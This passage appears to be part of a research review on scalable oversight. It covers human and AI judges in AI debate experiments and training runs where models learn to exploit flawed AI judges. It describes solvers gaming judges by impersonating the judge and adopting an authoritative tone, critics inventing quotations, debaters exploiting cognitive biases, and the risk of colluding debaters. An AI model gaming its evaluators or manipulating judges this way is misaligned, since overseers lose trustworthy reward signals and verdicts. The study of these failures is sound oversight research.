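Rahman and colleagues emphasise that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points (not statistically significant) among sceptics. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

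Consultants often changed judges' minds, both toward the right answer and away from it. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, but those who started out right stayed right only 49 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate changed minds more selectively. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies.

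In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a similar contrast with a stronger model and less familiar subjects. Their 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and planets outside the solar system. Each person either read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

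The debate group's low starting accuracy could exaggerate its improvement. People who do badly by chance on unfamiliar questions tend to do better when asked again, and the experiment had no group that simply answered twice. But two other groups also read a debate before going on to a discussion. The published figures for all three groups add up to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent, with 58 switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switching the other way. Bad luck at the start can't explain this gain, because the combined group started close to 50 percent. This ten-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the sixteen points in the main condition.

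Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. In their test, 89 people answered a question, read a debate, and then answered a different question on the same topic. 50.6 percent were right before the debate and 58.4 percent after it, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

### People who started out wrong

Rahman and colleagues' two groups had different views of the pandemic but were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so scepticism hardly predicted mistakes on these claims. The experiment shows that debate can help people of either outlook, but it is weak evidence that debate can correct mistakes that their outlook causes.

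Their results by confidence level are more relevant to stubborn biases. Debate corrected 61.5 percent of the judges who started out wrong with a confidence of 40 or less out of 100, and 33.3 percent of those who started out wrong with a confidence of 70 or more. Consultancy corrected 41.9 percent of the more confident group, though the difference from debate could be chance.

Carro and colleagues chose their questions so that a mistaken general belief would lead to specific mistakes. For example, participants first said whether humans had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research and concluded such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed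 will find the false statement more plausible. Participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs about two thirds of the time.

For the 324 people who read a debate on the question they were answering, the published results by general belief add up as follows.

| General belief | People | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 181 | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken | 143 | 28.0% | 44.1% |

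Debate helped people with a mistaken belief more, partly because they had more room to improve, but most of them still gave the wrong answer afterwards. Carro and colleagues found that such people's accuracy stayed below 50 percent in every format. The researchers treat the results by belief as descriptive because no change within a belief group was statistically significant.

### What voting added

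Carro and colleagues got their highest human accuracy by combining verdicts. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated each group's vote from its members' individual verdicts. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Each increase amounts to only two of the 72 groups, so it is weak evidence that weighting by confidence improves accuracy.

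One explanation for the large gain is that debate moved the typical judge from below 50 percent accuracy to above it, and voting then amplified a majority that had become right. The overall figures fit this well. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p²(3 − 2p), which changes about 1.5 times as fast as p when p is near one half. The 216 participants' individual accuracy rose by 13 points, which would predict a gain of 19.5 points for the groups, and the groups gained 19.4. Debate therefore produced most of the improvement, and voting made the groups' gain about half again as large as the individual gain.

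But the explanation fails when we separate the groups by belief. In groups where most members had the correct general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 66.7 to 83.3 percent. In groups where most members had the mistaken belief, it rose from 19.4 to 41.7 percent. Neither kind of group crossed 50 percent, but the overall figure did because it averages 36 groups of each kind. Carro and colleagues had balanced the two beliefs among their participants by removing people at random when one belief was too common.

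Therefore, not everyone shared the mistaken belief. If a developer's evaluators all held it and were each right 44 percent of the time after a debate, independently of one another, a majority vote of three would be right 41 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven only 34 percent. The debate would still be worthwhile, because a single person with this belief was right only 28 percent of the time without a debate.

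Discussing a debate afterward did not make people more accurate. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Navajas and colleagues had found that discussion in groups of five made estimates much more accurate. Perhaps discussion helped those groups because their members knew different things, whereas these participants had all just read the same arguments. Another 105 people each discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be due to chance.

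### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in front of AI judges, with less encouraging results. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but the fall was not statistically significant.

The researchers instructed models to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief, so that some judges would start out wrong. Among judges given the mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after debate and GPT-5.2's fell from 17 to 6 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose, but only from 4 to 20 percent. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may keep a belief because it was instructed to hold it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about AI judges that learned a misconception in training.

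Larger panels did not help significantly. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and, in half the panels, gave most of the judges the mistaken belief. After debate, the majority vote was right 53.8 percent of the time with three judges and 56.3 percent with seven. When most judges on a three-judge panel had the mistaken belief, the vote was right 12.1 percent of the time both before and after debate. With seven judges and votes weighted by confidence, accuracy was 62.1 percent after debate, down from 63.1 percent before.

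Letting the AI judges talk to one another improved accuracy only in mixed panels. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their average accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. When the seven judges came from five different models, it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. In the panels of identical judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong answer only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong answer 27.8 percent of the time.

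Diversity may explain this result, but so may other differences between the panels. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, and they were more accurate before the debate. Judges assigned the mistaken belief followed it least closely in mixed panels, so these panels may have done better partly because fewer of their members were really biased. Forcing identical judges to agree was clearly harmful, reducing the accuracy of three-judge panels from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

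Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o personas matching their human participants' backgrounds and opinions about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates in which the debaters had access to the judge's persona, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge.

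### When the judge already trusts the model

A judge who always believed the consultants in these experiments would be right half the time. Real AI systems are right more often than that, and the people checking them know it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by telling participants that a model was usually but not always correct. The model was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

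In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with an older OpenAI model. Half first read arguments a model had written for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. Those who read the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people who had only the chat, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. Both groups scored below the 75 percent they could have got by accepting the model's answers.

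The arguments did make people more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, which are the cases that matter most for oversight. This finding comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. The arguments worked by weakening people's trust in the model. Because the model was usually right, people who read the arguments stated less accurate probabilities overall.

Some people also found the right answer without really understanding the model's mistake. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone was right even though the model had been wrong in earlier testing. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, people got useful information from the model, often by noticing that it contradicted itself. That method would fail against a model that was consistently wrong.

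The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then had about 20 minutes to do research online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. Ten people who did their research without any AI help were also right 73 percent of the time. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggested points were likely to help.

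Researching GPT-4's answers made the participants more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, and a bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirming any detail in an answer may have made participants surer of the whole answer.

Their scores also suggest that they made the same mistakes. Among people who saw GPT-4's answer but no list, scores had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If each person had had an independent 74 percent chance of answering each of the 48 questions correctly, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. Scores can be closer together than that only if people tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. The published figures imply an error correlation of roughly 0.6, at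 which a panel of any size would be worth at most about 1.7 independent judges. Some questions were probably harder for everyone, which would produce this pattern, but so would people following the same AI answer.

An earlier result had looked more promising, with Samuel Bowman and colleagues reporting in 2022 that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. A conference version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, also titled *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reanalysed those conversations. On factual questions, people who ended up right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

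A person using that strategy can beat the model without being able to detect its errors. Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time and a person knows the answers to a random fifth of the questions. The person scores 80 percent by answering those and copying the model on the rest. The advantage disappears once the model gets right every question the person can answer. The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on a reading task, where people couldn't have known the answers in advance.

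Recchia and colleagues warn against generalizing their results to all scalable oversight, because they tested only simple methods and did not test multi-turn debate, in which each side can answer the other.

### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

The debaters in these experiments tried to persuade people, but the researchers did not direct them to exploit particular human biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, directed debaters to exploit such biases in 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both could use only facts from the story, which the judges had not read.

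In 64 of the debates, one side also argued in a style meant to exploit a known bias. The four styles relied on first impressions, faulty logic, technical language or length. Liu and colleagues gave each style to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

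The manipulative styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant by itself, and the experiment was too small to show whether one style worked better than another.

Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates on six AI models. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it, and they had the rest rewritten. A typical attempt to use these styles might therefore have less effect than 8.6 points. But training also selects arguments that work on a judge, and does so more strongly than this screening did. The arguments selected here also worked on people, so a developer who trains debaters against AI judges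 could end up with debaters that exploit human judges.

The main analysis combines debates in which such rhetoric supported the right accusation with debates in which it supported the wrong one, so the result doesn't show that the rhetoric helps lies more than truths. If both sides used it equally well, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues tested only debates in which one side used it. Even if the effects did cancel out, training would still reward each debater for using it.

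People who recognised the manipulation may have resisted it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. This difference may not show that exposing a bias to the judge helps, because participants answered the question about manipulation after giving their verdict, and those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

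Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. However, each story was shown in only one order, so the gap may come from differences between the two pairs of stories. Carro and colleagues controlled for this in a test of AI judges by presenting every debate in both orders. Gemma, a small open model, was right 68 percent of the time when the correct argument came first and 27 percent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

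### How the findings fit together

These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rahman, Carro and their colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and compared debate with an adviser who was right half the time. Recchia and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a model that was right three quarters of the time, which is much harder to beat. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another. A debate could improve on a person's first guess, do no better than trusting a good model, and still be vulnerable to rhetoric.

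Combining two of the results gives a rough estimate of how much one-sided rhetoric could change judges' accuracy. After a debate, Carro and colleagues' participants were right 58.6 percent of the time. Rhetoric as effective as that in the detective debates would have lowered this to 50 percent if only the dishonest side had used it, erasing most of the gain from debate, and raised it to 67 percent if only the honest side had. These figures are only illustrative because the two experiments used different tasks.

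How well debate corrects judges probably also depends on the kind of error. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Their human participants knew little about the subjects, while the AI judges already had the relevant facts and were following an assigned belief. If Carro and colleagues are right, debate should be better at correcting a shared gap in knowledge than a shared habit of trusting long or confident answers.

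None of the four teams tested judges who all shared one bias against debaters trained to exploit it.

| Study | Did the judges share an error? | How the researchers produced the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Their outlooks differed, but both groups were right more often than not | Instructed GPT-4o to argue an assigned side |
| Recchia and colleagues | They shared trust in one model | Asked a model to argue for each answer once |
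| Carro and colleagues | About half had a mistaken belief | Instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to defend fixed statements |
| Liu and colleagues | Researchers did not measure it beforehand | Instructed models to use biased styles and screened the results |

Such an experiment would start with questions that most people get wrong for the same reason. The researchers would train debaters by rewarding them according to the verdicts of people with that bias, then test new judges who also have it. The most important result would be whether individual judges' accuracy rose above 50 percent, which would determine whether adding judges helped or hurt. The closest existing case is Carro and colleagues' participants with mistaken beliefs, who were right 44 percent of the time after hearing debaters with no special training. Training could lower that figure by teaching the dishonest side to exploit the belief,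 or raise it by teaching the honest side to explain what is wrong with it.

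## Experiments that train models against flawed AI judges

Training a model can take tens of thousands of verdicts, far more than the debate experiments with people collected. In each training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), an AI judge marked 76,800 answers. At a minute per answer, a person would need 1,280 hours for a single run. Researchers studying how a model learns to exploit its judge therefore usually use AI judges, which also lets them pick a judge weaker than the model it oversees.

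Experiments that train models against flawed AI judges mostly use mathematics problems, because their answers are known. The researchers hide the answers from the model and the judge, and use them only to measure how often the model is right. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy stays flat or falls, the model must be exploiting the judge's errors.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in high-school mathematics competitions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed the judge.

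In the simpler arrangement, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and both copies kept learning. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted a solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
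|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the solver increasingly added remarks that impersonated the judge. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by 60 percent. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

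The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two extra points of accuracy. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The two-point gain comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overestimate its certainty because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. Slower learning may also explain part of the stability. In the runs with a critic, the learning rate was a quarter as high and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. However, the solver and the critic both seem to have stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and accuracy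 held up after that.

### More votes did not help

Each reward already averaged eight votes, but all eight came from the same judge. Averaging therefore reduced the noise but not the judge's stable errors, which the solver could still learn.

Averaging over different judges may not be enough either. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics. Its reward depended on the probabilities that four different models, including the one being trained, assigned to each answer being correct. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges rated as correct even when the solution was wrong. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to polling a group of people, which reduces noise but leaves systematic bias.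 When they instead used one judge and gave it the true answer to 1 percent of the problems, the collapse largely disappeared.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how far a search for high scores can exploit a panel. Suppose a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the panel's average error is bell-shaped with mean zero and variance v, the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most

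√(2v ln K)

on average. With v = 1, that is about 2.1 points for ten answers and 3.7 for a thousand. Hiring more judges lowers v only until the error they share is all that remains.

### The critic exploits the judge too

A critic that gets rewarded for every rejection also has an incentive to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favored long critiques, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. If the solver loses whatever it writes, a right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one, so training does not favor right answers.

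To counter this, the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar results, but they may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle mistake. The remedy also depended on the researchers noticing that the judge overrated length, and it would not correct a bias they had missed.

Even with the limits, the critic was not honest. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did because the reward had overridden the instructions. It convinced the judge by pointing out skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers and insisted in capital letters that the judge reject the solution.

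Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. Accepting this seems reasonable if the critic's tricks work equally well against all answers, but a trick that works better against right answers would still mislead the solver.

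The useful critiques that Kenton and colleagues describe pointed out mathematical errors in particular solutions. The judge could use them without learning anything about its own biases. Such critiques do less than exposing a bias would, but they may be enough for training.

### A weaker judge and a more knowledgeable critic

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than fifty words. The solver exploited this judge sooner than it had exploited the ordinary judge. A critique helped, and letting the solver reply to it helped more, although the reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge. With both the critique and the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critique alone.

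The extra round improved the judge's verdicts, although the debaters' conduct did not improve. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides.

A more knowledgeable critic might not have helped much. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge too resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, the difficulty was getting the judge to accept a true objection, which t measures in the earlier condition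 for debate to favour the right answer.

Several simpler remedies failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge was shown two solutions and asked which was better, as in ordinary preference training, than when it was shown one. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more steeply. In preliminary tests, using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than using none.

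However, when Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, training on the judge's verdicts taught it to ignore that instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. They regard this as a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might not change so easily.

Another of their experiments suggests why models in training learn to exploit shared errors so readily. Cutting the training problems to a fifth made a solver rewarded for correct answers do much worse on new problems, but a solver rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward on them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same across all questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. A few exploitable problems could then be enough for a solver to learn a trick that works on almost any problem.

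### Two less encouraging comparisons

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of another team that trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. Accuracy rose in that team's experiment too, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge became less reliable as training went on.

A critic can make the judge reject most right answers while the solver still gains by being right. Suppose the critic's attacks lower the judge's acceptance rate from 90 to 40 percent for right answers and from 50 to 10 percent for wrong ones. The judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, by 30 percentage points, so the solver still has a reason to answer correctly.

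Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and its judge could already mark most of them correctly. They think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The tight word limits on critiques may have mattered as much, given what happened without them. The critic had the last word in both teams' experiments, so that can't explain the difference.

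Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with a judge. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone reduced accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, but choosing the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using ordinary ones.

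This appears to contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to learn too. However, selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions is much weaker pressure than a full training run, in which a solver can learn to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic may help only after the solver has started to do this. The main experiments also covered just 28 problems, too few to detect a small benefit.

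### When a judge should listen to a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied when a critique improves an AI judge's verdicts, without training any of the models. One copy of a stronger model solved a problem, and a second copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model from the same company then gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer with no critic.

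In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics to the original code and logic tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the judge's accuracy changed when there was a critic. Changes marked with an asterisk could be due to chance.

| Stronger model and judge | Code | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 | +2.5 | |
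| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.3* | +5.0 | |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +0.6* | +1.5* | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | | | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | | | +10.9 |

Some of this benefit comes from a weak baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did as well when it saw only the solution as when it read a full debate. Debate appeared to help because it was compared with a judge that also read the solver's defense of its solution, which made the verdicts worse. The large gains on code and logic remain when debate is compared with a judge that sees only the solution.

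On the original code and logic tasks, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge met neither condition on code. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it did its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. With only five pairs of models, the researchers could not separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

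Even where debate helped, the later analysis makes the judges' checking look weaker. Elasky and colleagues found that on code, the larger Qwen judge recognised 87.5 percent of the cases it should have when the critic was right, but only 46.6 percent when the critic was wrong. They conclude that judges are probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. Difficult problems would explain part of the drop, because they would make both the judge and the critic err.

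A judge that follows a better-informed critic will improve if the critic's stated verdict matches its own assessment. The critics in this study could agree with the solution, whereas the critic in Kenton and colleagues' training was rewarded only for rejections, so a judge that followed it would have rejected everything. Using a judge and critic from the same model family adds another risk, because models often share mistakes and a critic can't point out an error that it also makes.

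### Wrong answers that fool a whole panel

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that supplies its own reward. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, it approved 72 percent of its answers before training and 94 percent after, while its accuracy was about 20 percent both times.

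Zhou then showed the answers to other judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three unanimously | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

Requiring unanimity is much stricter than taking a majority vote, but in the most favourable of three runs, a panel with this rule still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted only about 64 percent of the right ones in that run, so its verdict had become nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65 percent of the wrong answers.

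Correlation between the judges explains only part of this failure. Three independent judges with the error rates in the last column would together have accepted 47 percent of the wrong answers. The greater problem is that training against one judge also raised the error rates of the others. Measuring the panel's error correlation before training would not have revealed that this would happen.

On a smaller set of problems, training on the panel's unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent and left accuracy unchanged. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

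Zhou had deliberately made the problems hard for the model by suppressing its reasoning. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, and a model that is usually right gives its judge few wrong answers to approve. When the model could reason at length, it was right about 84 percent of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points after training. The critics of Wen and colleagues' reading experiment had made a similar point about a model that can't find the right answer. Chance also affects the outcome, since approval became inflated in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model.

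Lyu and colleagues likewise found that models exploited their judges only on hard problems. They also found that the first of a judge's flaws to be exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates, how often the model produces that kind of answer and how often the judge accepts it. If 2 percent of a model's answers have a flaw that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time, the flaw earns reward on 1.2 percent of answers. A flaw that occurs in 0.5 percent of answers and is accepted 90 percent of the time earns reward on only 0.45 percent. The rule was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred. Lyu and colleagues had planted the flaws in the models beforehand, because they were otherwise too rare to matter. Still, the result suggests that testing a judge alone won't show which of its biases a model will exploit during training.

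Zhou almost eliminated the problem by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer while working. When Zhou instead told it to recompute the answer and reject the model's answer if uncertain, it still accepted 72 percent. The judge could solve 93 percent of these problems, but seeing a plausible answer had kept it from doing so. Kenton and colleagues' judge, whose assessments shrank during training, may have had the same difficulty.

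Rewarding the model based on the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer also prevented the exploitation during training. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answer is short enough to compare exactly. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made the weakest judge slightly worse. The method is therefore least useful when the model knows more than its judge, which is also when oversight is hardest.

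### From AI judges to people

The central pattern also appears with human evaluators. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy barely improved, and people were confident in many of their mistaken approvals.

The particular tricks are less likely to work on people. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a remark made to look as if it came from the evaluator. People can also learn, so they might notice a repeated phrase, as ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery, whereas an AI judge that researchers never update will keep misjudging answers that contain the same phrase. People are less likely to notice if each of them sees only a few answers.

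The benefits of a critic may not carry over in full either. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a gap between people and a far more capable model could produce different failures. A judge can also check the step that a mathematical objection points to, but may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only persuasive when the dispute is about whether an essay is good or an experiment is worth running. Debate also depends on the two models competing, and Kenton and colleagues warn that models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

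Answering first might help people who can work out the answer themselves, but there is little evidence that it would help with harder questions. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who researched questions without AI help were right about as often as those who started from GPT-4's answer.

Kenton and colleagues expect current AI systems, rather than people, to give most of the verdicts on the next generation. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, which no one could read in time. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. An AI judge in an experiment would then represent the judges used in practice rather than stand in for a person, but the judge and the auditors could both miss errors caused by a bias they share.

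## Repairing the training signal instead of persuading the evaluator

A critic can help only if the judge listens to it, but a developer can also correct the judge's verdict before a model learns from it. The software company would need evidence that the reviewers' two extra points for length are a mistake before subtracting them. Researchers have looked for such evidence in models of human error, in a strong model's existing knowledge, and in how well different models' answers predict one another.

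### Values and errors that explain the same choices

The reviewers may care only about finding the bug and give extra points for length by mistake, or they may enjoy a full account and think it is worth two points. As with people's preference for lists, both explanations predict the same scores, so the company can't tell from the scores whether to subtract anything.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any R, some planner produces that behaviour. More data would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

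When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this makes things no better. Three absurd explanations fit the reviewers' scores perfectly:

| What the reviewers want | How they pursue it |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Fixed habits produce every score |
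| To give exactly the scores they give | Perfectly |
| To avoid giving exactly those scores | They always do the opposite of what they want |

These explanations are among the shortest available because each needs little more than a description of the scores. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the reviewers want the reverse of everything and consistently act against what they want. A system that adopted this opposite explanation would predict the reviewers perfectly while working against them.

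People recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A developer who wants to correct a bias has to supply some such assumption explicitly.

### Known answers and assumptions about error

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid towards squares they valued. Some gave in to small rewards along the way, some could see only nearby rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how these people planned, then inferred from their moves which squares they valued.

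In one version, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 examples, so it could learn the biases from those and correct for them in the rest. In the other, the network got no true rewards but started from the assumption that people plan perfectly, and adjusted from there. Both versions assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues scored each version by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward it collected. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the version that used known rewards scored 89.5 percent, and the version that started by assuming near-perfect planning scored 86.4 percent. A network that assumed people were perfectly rational and never adjusted that assumption scored 67.0 percent. One that learned rewards and biases together, with no starting assumption,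 scored 2.6 percent, which is about what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

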